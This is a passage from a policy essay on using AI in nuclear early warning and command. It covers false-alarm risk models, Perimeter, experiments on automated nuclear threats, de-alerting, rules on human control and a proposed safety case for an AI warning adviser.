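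Participants, both people and models, would first estimate the probability of an attack and then recommend a response. This would let the researchers distinguish misreading the evidence from willingness to use force. Participants would need to know how common attacks were in the test, because a set in which half the warnings were real would otherwise teach them to expect far too many attacks. The researchers would count false alarms and misses separately and run each model several times, varying the wording and order of the evidence.

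There should be at least three groups: officers alone, models alone, and officers who see a model's assessment.

The experiment would not have to be very large. If officers misjudged 10 per cent of the cases and a model 5 per cent, about 430 independent judgements from each would give a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Twenty officers judging 22 cases each would provide enough if their judgements were independent, but one confusing case could mislead them all, so in practice the experiment should collect more. A test of this size could show whether a model makes fewer errors than trained officers on hard cases, and on which kinds of case it does worse, but it could not show that a model errs only once in a million warnings.

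## Whether fewer warning errors would reduce the risk of war

The effect of fewer errors on stability depends on how leaders and their rivals respond to better warning. Geist and Lohn assumed that fewer errors would increase stability.

### Three factors in a mistaken launch

Counting only the false alarms that reach a leader, we can write the risk as a product:

mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × chance that the leader believes one × chance that a leader who believes it launches

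Barrett and colleagues built their model of accidental war from similar parts, but combined a leader's belief in an alarm and the decision to launch in one probability. It helps to separate them here because belief depends on the warning system's reputation, while the decision to launch depends on war plans and on how safe the leader thinks the country's forces are. Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms.

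In the following invented example, a new AI-assisted system sends the leader a tenth as many false alarms as the old one.

| System | False alarms | Chance of belief | Chance of launch if believed | Mistaken launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 in 10 years | 2% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 years |
| New, trusted no more than the old | 1 in 100 years | 2% | 10% | 1 in 50,000 years |
| New, trusted more | 1 in 100 years | 20% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 years |
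| New, trusted more, with leaders readier to launch | 1 in 100 years | 20% | 30% | 1 in about 1,700 years |

The gain from fewer false alarms vanishes if leaders' belief in warnings rises tenfold. If real attacks came once in 500 years and both systems detected them all, a warning would have about a 2 per cent chance of being real under the old system and 17 per cent under the new one. Leaders whose belief matched those chances would make about 15 per cent fewer mistaken launches with the new system, but that reduction would disappear if they put the chance at 20 per cent, which is only slightly too high.

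This effect is limited because belief can't exceed 100 per cent. Belief that starts at 2 per cent can grow at most fiftyfold, so greater trust alone could not offset a hundredfold cut in false alarms.

Designers can also try to keep operators from believing a warning too strongly. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the Soviet computer in 1983 showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a flash. Showing the word "flash" instead would have left the interpretation to him, but it would have added a step when time was short.

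### What leaders might do with better warning

A government that trusts its sensors may rely more on launch on warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) reported that Chinese military officers were arguing for an early-warning system together with forces on alert. China now has much of the hardware for this. But the officers may have wanted the sensors because they already wanted to be able to launch on warning, so this does not show that better warning changed their thinking.

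*Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, a policy brief based on Podvig's research, opposed helping Russia repair its warning system because upgrades would add new parts to an already complex system and increase confidence in it, and so would most likely raise the risk. The brief recommended helping Russia adapt its procedures to the loss of early warning, which would almost certainly move it away from launch on warning. This was risky because it depended on how Russian leaders would respond to having less warning. They might have learned to wait, or they might have become more nervous, and Horowitz and colleagues expect insecure states to turn to automation. Russia has since launched new warning satellites anyway.

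Better warning could also make leaders more patient. A leader who fears that the sensors will miss an attack has a reason to act on weak signs, and that reason is weaker if the system rarely misses one. But patience also requires forces that would survive a first strike. A leader without them would still have a reason to fire before an attack landed, and better warning would only make the information about when to do so more reliable.

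The time that AI saves could also either raise or lower the risk of war. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists faster decision-making and better warning and targeting among the effects of AI, but warns that new vulnerabilities and uncertainty could still raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. Chatham House hopes that leaders would use the extra time to de-escalate.

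In Barrett and colleagues' model, two more minutes to explain an apparent submarine-launched attack on the United States would cut the share of alarms left unexplained from about 40 to about 22 per cent. But planners could instead use the two minutes to make launch on warning possible against submarine-launched missiles, which at present may arrive too soon for it. The leader would then gain no time to think, but could fire in a situation where previously the only option was to wait. Governments can prevent this by making it a rule in advance that time saved in processing goes to the people deciding. It is hard to say whether they would keep to that rule in an arms race.

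Good forecasts might also encourage risk-taking, as Geist and Lohn feared. If an AI adviser halved the chance that a confrontation would turn nuclear, and its government then entered twice as many confrontations, the total risk would stay the same. If the adviser were less accurate than the government believed, the total risk would rise.

An accurate adviser would sometimes have the opposite effect, by showing a leader that a plan which looked safe would probably end in disaster. This effect depends heavily on whether leaders would heed unwelcome forecasts as readily as welcome ones. The language models in Payne's tournament sometimes badly underestimated their opponent's next move, which is the error most likely to make a bold plan look safe.

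### What a rival might do

Geist and Lohn thought that a rival without equally good intelligence would probably consider itself unacceptably vulnerable and become more suspicious. It would struggle to tell whether the stronger side had improved its warning to wait more safely or to attack at a moment of its own choosing.

Horowitz and colleagues describe the more hopeful possibility that each side's tools show that the other is not preparing an attack, which would give both less reason to strike first. Sharing data could extend this benefit to the weaker side, and governments have considered exchanging early-warning data in real time. However, a state that suspects its rival of planning an attack is unlikely to trust the rival's data in a crisis, when it would need that data most.

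Tracking the mobile missiles on which Russia and China rely is the hardest capability to make reassuring to a rival. Satellite images and software that show launchers leaving their garrisons could give early warning of an attack, but an attacker could also use them to target the launchers. A state that improves its warning this way could therefore frighten its rival.

RAND estimates that destroying one mobile launcher after a ten-minute missile flight would take three 475-kiloton warheads, which implies 300 warheads for 100 launchers. With 100-kiloton warheads, it would take 500. The attacker would also have to locate all the launchers at about the same time. Longer flights would make the task much harder, because doubling the flight time quadruples the area to be covered if a launcher can drive off in any direction.

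The attacker would also need near-perfect results. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes were independent, an average of five would survive. The chance of destroying all 100 would be less than 1 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 per cent.

The distance from which missiles are fired affects the result more than the tracking software does. Geist and Lohn found that accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could cover a launcher with one or two warheads. With flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough. But the attacker would have only minutes to act, and so would be under pressure to strike. A state that saw such weapons gathering near its borders might feel that it had to fire its own missiles before they were destroyed. Geist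 and Lohn proposed verifiable agreements to keep these weapons beyond a certain distance from the launchers. That seems more practical than limiting the tracking software, which inspectors could not easily see or count.

A tracking system that works poorly can still do damage, because the rival doesn't know how poorly it works. Geist and Lohn report that Russia had planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and depend on mobile ones. It then seems to have invested in Sarmat, a new heavy silo-based missile, because it feared the mobile ones would not survive. Sarmat would have to launch during an attack to be sure of surviving. If their reading is right, American progress in finding mobile missiles made Russia more dependent on its warning system, and made a false alarm in that system more dangerous to the United States. But the evidence for Russian motives comes largely from debates in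 the Russian military press, and Russia had other reasons to build a heavy missile, such as American missile defences.

### Perimeter and the reasons for giving up control

The discussion so far has assumed that a person makes the launch decision. A government may also want to hand over part of that decision to an automated system, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, often called Dead Hand.

According to Horowitz and colleagues, the Soviet leadership would have switched Perimeter on in a crisis. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the system detected one, it would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to stop came within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would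 fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic Perimeter was, and some said it never entered service. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviet Union apparently considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. They also cite Russian media accounts that Perimeter still exists and uses some form of AI, which outsiders can't check.

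Perimeter's builders kept it secret from the United States, which is odd for a deterrent, but according to the former officers, it was meant to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. Of the three factors, Perimeter was meant to reduce the chance of launch after a false alarm. It did this by adding another path to launch, with its own possible errors. However, a nuclear explosion combined with the loss of the General Staff is much harder to produce by mistake than a track on a screen.

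Baum's (2020) summary of a RAND paper on false alarms includes recommendations that the United States do what it can to make Russia less likely to activate Dead Hand, and that it visibly adjust its own forces to reduce the threat to Russia's. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for the United States to have its own dead hand, because new weapons leave so little time to respond.

Reducing human control could also serve an aggressive purpose, by making a threat to start a nuclear war more believable. Such a threat against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared confrontations between nuclear states to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because only the other driver can then avoid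 the crash. A state whose computer would launch automatically might gain the same advantage.

### Whether automated threats are more believable

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea with three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected such an attack. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it.

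| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear change (39% in both versions) |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant change | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

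In the first experiment, the share of respondents who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent when the threat was automated. But the automated version also stated that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the later experiments, and the effect on the public's willingness to defy the threat was too small to distinguish from chance.

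Members of Parliament thought an automated threat no more likely to be carried out than a non-automated one, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. Because it had only 117 participants and measured several outcomes, the result could also be partly due to chance.

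Making a nuclear threat explicit raised politicians' opposition to defying Russia more than automating it did. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also reports how they responded to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, their opposition was 0.39 points higher for an explicit threat under Putin's control than for the vague warning. Automating the explicit threat added another 0.18 points.

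The participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, a fact that a real government would find hard to establish. Horowitz and colleagues had noted in 2019 that a state can't easily demonstrate what its software will do, so it might give up control without gaining any credibility.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) treats the results as a warning that some states may be tempted to adopt automated launch systems, and does not recommend them. If a system launches on every warning, two of the three factors, the chances of belief and launch, rise to 100 per cent, and every false alarm leads to a nuclear strike. In the invented example, the new system would cause one mistaken launch every century instead of one every 5,000 years.

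All of this concerns machines that launch weapons, not AI advisers. Because a leader can ignore advice, an AI adviser does not commit anyone to launching or make a threat more believable. But the hypothetical Russian system acted on early warning, and a government that had come to trust an AI warning system would have one less practical reason not to connect it to a launcher.

### More time instead of better warning

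Governments can also reduce the risk by making a launch less likely after a warning, whatever the warning's quality. One method is de-alerting, or making physical changes so that missiles take longer to fire. Common Dreams' *US and Russian Generals Call for Reducing Risk of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2015) mentions a safety switch in American silos that already prevents launches while maintenance crews are inside. Removing the warheads would be more drastic. The other method is to give up the policy of launch on warning without altering the missiles.

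Russia and the United States adopted de-targeting after the Cold War, and their missiles reportedly no longer aim at each other in peacetime. But Horowitz and colleagues cite estimates that either side could restore the targets in ten seconds, so de-targeting gives a leader no useful time to think.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), the retired American general James Cartwright and the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin described launch on warning as a leftover from Cold War doctrine. They argued that the threat of retaliation after an attack was enough to deter one. Their argument gains support from a remark by Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, although reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent.

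Science for Peace, a Canadian group, calculates that the risk of accidental war would fall by about half if one side gave up launch on warning, and that the risk from false warnings would be zero if both did. The first figure depends on the two sides being equally likely to launch on a false warning. If Russia accounted for 80 per cent of the risk because of its shorter warning times and weaker sensors, the United States would remove only 20 per cent by giving up launch on warning. The second figure depends on leaders keeping to the policy even when they believe that missiles are on their way.

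The main objection is that de-alerting could make a crisis more dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear policy review, which rejected lowering alert rates because an adversary might have an incentive to attack "before 're-alerting' was complete". Both sides could also race to get their missiles ready, each taking the other's preparations as a sign of attack.

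Ford (2010), in *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, adds that de-alerting might shorten the time for decisions. Leaders would have to decide early in a crisis whether to ready their missiles, which would be provocative, whereas leaders with missiles already on alert could leave them alone. He says the two sides of the debate are looking at different time horizons, since supporters want more minutes after a warning and opponents want more days before one.

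Replies to the objection vary in strength. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concluded that states could lower alert levels without creating instability. It called the current reasoning for alert circular, since each side keeps forces on alert because the other does. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked at a research centre of the Russian General Staff, reached a similar conclusion about stability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on technological risks, wants governments to take forces off alert and also eliminate the option of launching on warning. A state that does not intend to fire before warheads land gains little by rushing its silo-based missiles back to readiness.

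That last reply is much more convincing for the United States, which has submarines, than for a state that doubts any of its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Partial measures may not help either. Podvig found that cutting the warheads on high alert to about 500 on each side would not lower the risk of accidental launch, because it would hardly change how vulnerable Russia's forces are to a first strike.

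Giving up launch on warning is easier than physical de-alerting because a state can change its own plans without an agreement, while most people think de-alerting would need intrusive inspections. Science for Peace even considers verification undesirable, because an attacker unsure whether the policy had changed would still have to fear an immediate response. But a rival that can't see that the policy has changed has no reason to relax its own posture, and a frightened president could reverse the decision.

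Ford prefers to keep the option of launching on warning but make it less attractive, by building command systems that would survive an attack, so that leaders could wait and still respond. He also suggests missile defences to guard against a single missile or a false alarm like the one caused by a Norwegian rocket in 1995. Sturdier command systems would frighten a rival less than missile defences, which Russia already regards as a threat to its ability to retaliate.

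In the invented example, reducing the chance of launch after a believed warning from 10 to 1 per cent would lower the rate of mistaken launches as much as a tenfold cut in false alarms, without giving leaders more reason to believe the next alarm. However, it could raise other risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) reports that in the model Barrett and colleagues developed there, lowering alert levels for part of the time reduced the risk of accidental nuclear war. The institute declined to recommend the measure until someone had studied its effect on deliberate war, which the model leaves out.

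## What governments require of AI in nuclear command

Governments have made several public promises about who may decide to use nuclear weapons, but they have set no public standard for how often the AI advice behind such a decision may be wrong.

### Rules about who decides

The main American policy is in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of Congress's yearly National Defense Authorization Act. The first half gives the "sense of Congress", a nonbinding opinion. Congress saw opportunities for AI to strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, but urged "particular care" that AI not put the country's most critical strategic assets at greater risk. The second half states the policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the way weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must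 take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

All of these concern the weapons themselves or the steps after a president has decided. If an AI adviser mistook sunlight on clouds for an attack, the president believed it, and officers turned their launch keys by hand, people would have taken every action the section requires of them. A lawyer might argue that the rule requiring two kinds of sensor is also a nuclear safeguard, but the section does not mention that rule. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, says in its statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning.

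Military officials describe the human role more loosely. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports their view that people must stay "in or at least on the loop". A system with a person in the loop does nothing until that person acts, whereas a person on the loop supervises a system that acts unless someone stops it. The officials also say that no machine will ever decide by itself to use nuclear weapons.

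The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Some require the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks for its own use of AI, and one creates a committee of senior officials to make policy on matters such as evaluation. A stricter nuclear rule may follow in the act for 2027, which was still a bill in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft omits a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a few days earlier.

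The Senate draft also comes closer than Section 1638 to setting a standard of reliability. Pentagon testers would have to ensure that military AI works as expected "against adaptive adversaries" and is "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". The draft apparently gives no figure for an acceptable number of failures, and it is unclear whether it would cover software that only advises a warning crew. The Pentagon has meanwhile proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

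Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of the meeting. This differs slightly from Section 1638, which is about carrying out the decision, though Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treated the two as the same policy. Neither covers the advice that a leader receives before deciding.

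After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements from the talks included this agreement. China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 agreement did, but it requires only human involvement, which is weaker than human control.

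Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to maintaining human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Missile warning informs such decisions, so the promise covers an AI adviser. But it sets no standard for the accuracy of the information, and a crew that approves every report from a machine arguably counts as involved. Russia did not join the promise. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly called on nuclear states to keep human control over command systems that use AI. The resolution passed by a large majority, but the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it, and such resolutions are not legally binding.

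The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements must now turn the principle of human launch authority into practical safeguards. The American rules on weapon software give some idea of what such safeguards look like.

### What the rules on weapon software cover

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual last changed in 2022, is far more exact than any of these promises. It applies to software that handles data used to target, authorise, arm, launch, release, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon. The list does not include missile warning or software that advises leaders.

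The manual's coding rules would be difficult for a machine-learning system to meet, though they do not ban machine learning by name. Only certified versions of the software may go into service, so a system that kept learning in service would soon be in breach. The code must run the same way every time, and reviewers must find it "intelligible and easily audited". Engineers could freeze a trained classifier and rewrite it in C, one of the three programming languages the manual recommends, so that it always gave the same answer to the same input. But its behaviour would still depend on thousands or millions of numbers, and no reviewer could tell from them why it gave a particular answer. Calling those numbers data would not exempt them from the rules, because the manual counts data files that affect a weapon's operation as software.

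The manual also excludes general-purpose computers, on which a large language model would normally run, from any component that can affect a signal to arm or launch a weapon. However, a programme office may ask for a deviation from this or any other requirement.

The manual also exempts software for planning aircraft missions from nuclear safety certification, because an operator enters the targeting data into the weapon system and so supplies what the manual calls human intent. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop weapons from acting without a person's command, but an officer who copies out a wrong recommendation also supplies human intent.

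Some of these rules may have changed. In June 2025, more than 80 specialists met for three days and rewrote the manual, partly to keep up with emerging technology (Segura, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*). The Air Force Materiel Command (2025) expected the new edition later that year.

The military does set numerical standards for whether a launch order would get through. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 STRATCOM instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems, which requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to carry it out. Radio links from airborne command posts to the missile silos are rated green at 99 per cent connectivity and red below 96 per cent.

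STRATCOM's older warning procedures rate sensors by the share of the threat area they cover, which does not measure how often their reports are right. Hayes writes that the methods for assessing AI reliability in a modernised NC3 system are still opaque. A classified standard may exist, but outsiders cannot judge whether it is strict enough.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a country's nuclear systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

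In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed country to hold reviews that take account of AI. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, thinks AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology well enough before using it. She also wants governments to look beyond the command system to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, where AI could shape how leaders interpret a warning. She argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if that person depends on AI assessments.

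A review this broad could find AI where nuclear planners do not expect it, which was Shanahan's main worry. Reviewers might first have to work out how the existing system functions. Hayes quotes General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, telling Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost connectivity with the nuclear forces in 27 months, but that he "can't effectively explain that". Much of the system was about 50 years old, and he expected to have to replace it in about a decade.

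Reviews are also occasional, while AI software may change several times a year. A review could reveal that nobody had measured an adviser's error rate, but someone would still have to require the developer to provide that measurement.

### A safety case for a warning adviser

A safety case requires a system's developer to argue, before the system enters service, that it is safe enough for one stated use. The developer breaks a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence that critics can examine. For an AI that advises warning crews, the main claim might be that crews who use it raise fewer false alarms than crews who do not, and miss no more attacks. Nobody appears to have published a safety case for a nuclear warning system that uses AI.

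Civil nuclear power has more experience with safety cases, which British nuclear plants must have in order to operate. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, discusses how existing safety engineering and knowledge of human factors apply to AI.

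Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. A government that had already chosen an AI adviser could easily make the same assumption when preparing the adviser's safety case.

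#### The task and the limits on error

The safety case would have to begin with a narrow task, because evidence about one use reveals little about another. In policy options drawn from its February 2026 expert meeting, the Federation of American Scientists proposes tightly bounded roles for decision-support tools. A tool could move to a more sensitive job only after new review, testing and authorisation. If a filter that marked doubtful tracks began to estimate the chance of an attack, its old safety case would no longer apply. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, the Federation has also called for a way to assess the risks of AI across the whole command system.

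The main claim also requires a measured human baseline and separate limits for false alarms and misses. Advocates have done less work on these. The Federation wants tests of reliability, false alarms and how well people and AI perform as a team. It expects the threshold to be much higher than for ordinary software but proposes no figures. Testers would also have to measure how crews perform without the AI.

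Saltini and Pan propose limiting the chance of an accidental launch to one in ten million a year. This could be a starting point, but engineers would have to divide the limit among the parts of the command system. Suppose they allotted half of it to launches that begin with a false report from the AI adviser, and later safeguards stopped all but one in 1,000 such reports. The adviser could then issue only one false report every 20,000 years. If the safeguards stopped all but one in a million, it could issue one every 20 years.

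At 1,000 ambiguous events a year, the stricter figure is one error in 20 million events, which no trial could demonstrate. The looser figure is one in 20,000, which an error-free trial could support in about nine months if it used the 6,500 events a month that American crews track. But a developer relying on the looser figure would also have to show that the other safeguards, including a president under pressure, were extraordinarily good. In a safety case, the developer could more easily defend a claim of improvement over present crews than a promise of a particular yearly risk of war.

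#### Separation and hostile tests

A rule in the Air Force manual could help keep the AI adviser independent of the other warning channels. It lets developers update non-critical software frequently if that software receives data from the critical software over a one-way link. In a warning centre, the adviser could read sensor data over such a link and show its assessment on a separate screen, while the infrared and radar reports reached officers by their existing routes. The adviser could not then alter those reports, but it could still mislead an officer who looked at its screen first.

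The manual's testing rules would also be useful. For the most sensitive software, the testers must be independent of the developers in management, money and technical work. They write their own tests for sabotage and must keep their findings and procedures from the developers. With a learning system, this secrecy would also stop developers from training the software to pass the tests. Another rule requires developers to obtain certain programming tools without revealing the tools' nuclear purpose to the seller or anyone who might tamper with them. A buyer could obtain some training data the same way, but it could not hide from Russia its interest in Russian missile launches.

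These rules were written for conventional code, but an AI adviser would also face opponents who manipulate what the sensors detect without touching the code. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends testing for adversarial manipulation by having government and industry specialists attack the system together. The Senate draft's reference to adaptive adversaries suggests a similar concern.

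#### Trial, withdrawal and renewal

The Federation also asks for tests in realistic conditions. Running an AI system silently beside the existing one would test it on ordinary events, but not in a crisis. According to public information, the Space Force's false-track filter has passed only its proof of concept, which comes before such tests.

Governments should set rules for withdrawing a system before its trial starts, because officials who have bought it will be tempted to excuse its first failures. Suppose the agreed limit is one false alarm in 10,000 events and the system assesses 1,000 events a year. A system that just meets this limit will raise two or more false alarms in a year only about once in 200 years, so a rule to withdraw it after two in one year would rarely remove a good system. Missing a single real test launch might also justify withdrawal.

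The Senate draft would require ways for people to intervene or shut a system down, and a shared record of failures and near misses. Shutting down an advisory system is safer than shutting down the warning system itself, because the crew can go back to working without its advice. They can do so only if they still see the raw data and practise interpreting it.

Renewing an AI system's certification would be the most expensive requirement. The Federation wants testers to watch for model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. STRATCOM already requires the armed services to run enough tests each year to detect a given loss of reliability or accuracy in nuclear weapons, and a similar rule could apply to an AI adviser. The Air Force manual is stricter about critical weapon software, requiring new certification after any change to the code.

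Under a rule like that, supporting even a modest claim of one false alarm in 10,000 events would take nearly five months of error-free operation after each update. A contractor that updated its model every three months would never finish a trial. The military would have to use older models than the public does, or accept evidence about a version it no longer used. Older models seem the better choice for a filter, because its task changes slowly. For a language model that advises on escalation, an older version could be much less capable, but a newer one could behave very differently from the version before it.

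Most of these requirements have precedents, though few come from AI in nuclear warning.

| Part of the safety case | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Narrow task | The Space Force filter, designed only to deal with false tracks |
| Human baseline | Waymo's comparison with human drivers |
| Limits on both kinds of error | FAA limits on catastrophic failures in airliners, which do not separate false alarms from misses |
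| Independence from other channels | Separate infrared and radar reports in missile warning |
| Tests by opponents | The Air Force's sabotage checks on weapon software |
| Silent trial | The Space Force filter's proof of concept, which was not a live trial |
| Rules for withdrawal | Weapon software that returns to a safe state after a serious fault |
| Renewal after updates | New certification after changes to critical weapon software |

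A safety case also needs a reviewer with the power to reject it. Regulators do this for civil nuclear plants, and the Air Force Safety Center decides whether weapon software meets the manual's requirements. No public rule gives anyone the same power over an AI warning adviser. That reviewer would need both classified knowledge of the warning system and a detailed understanding of the model, and the Federation of American Scientists found that few people now have both.
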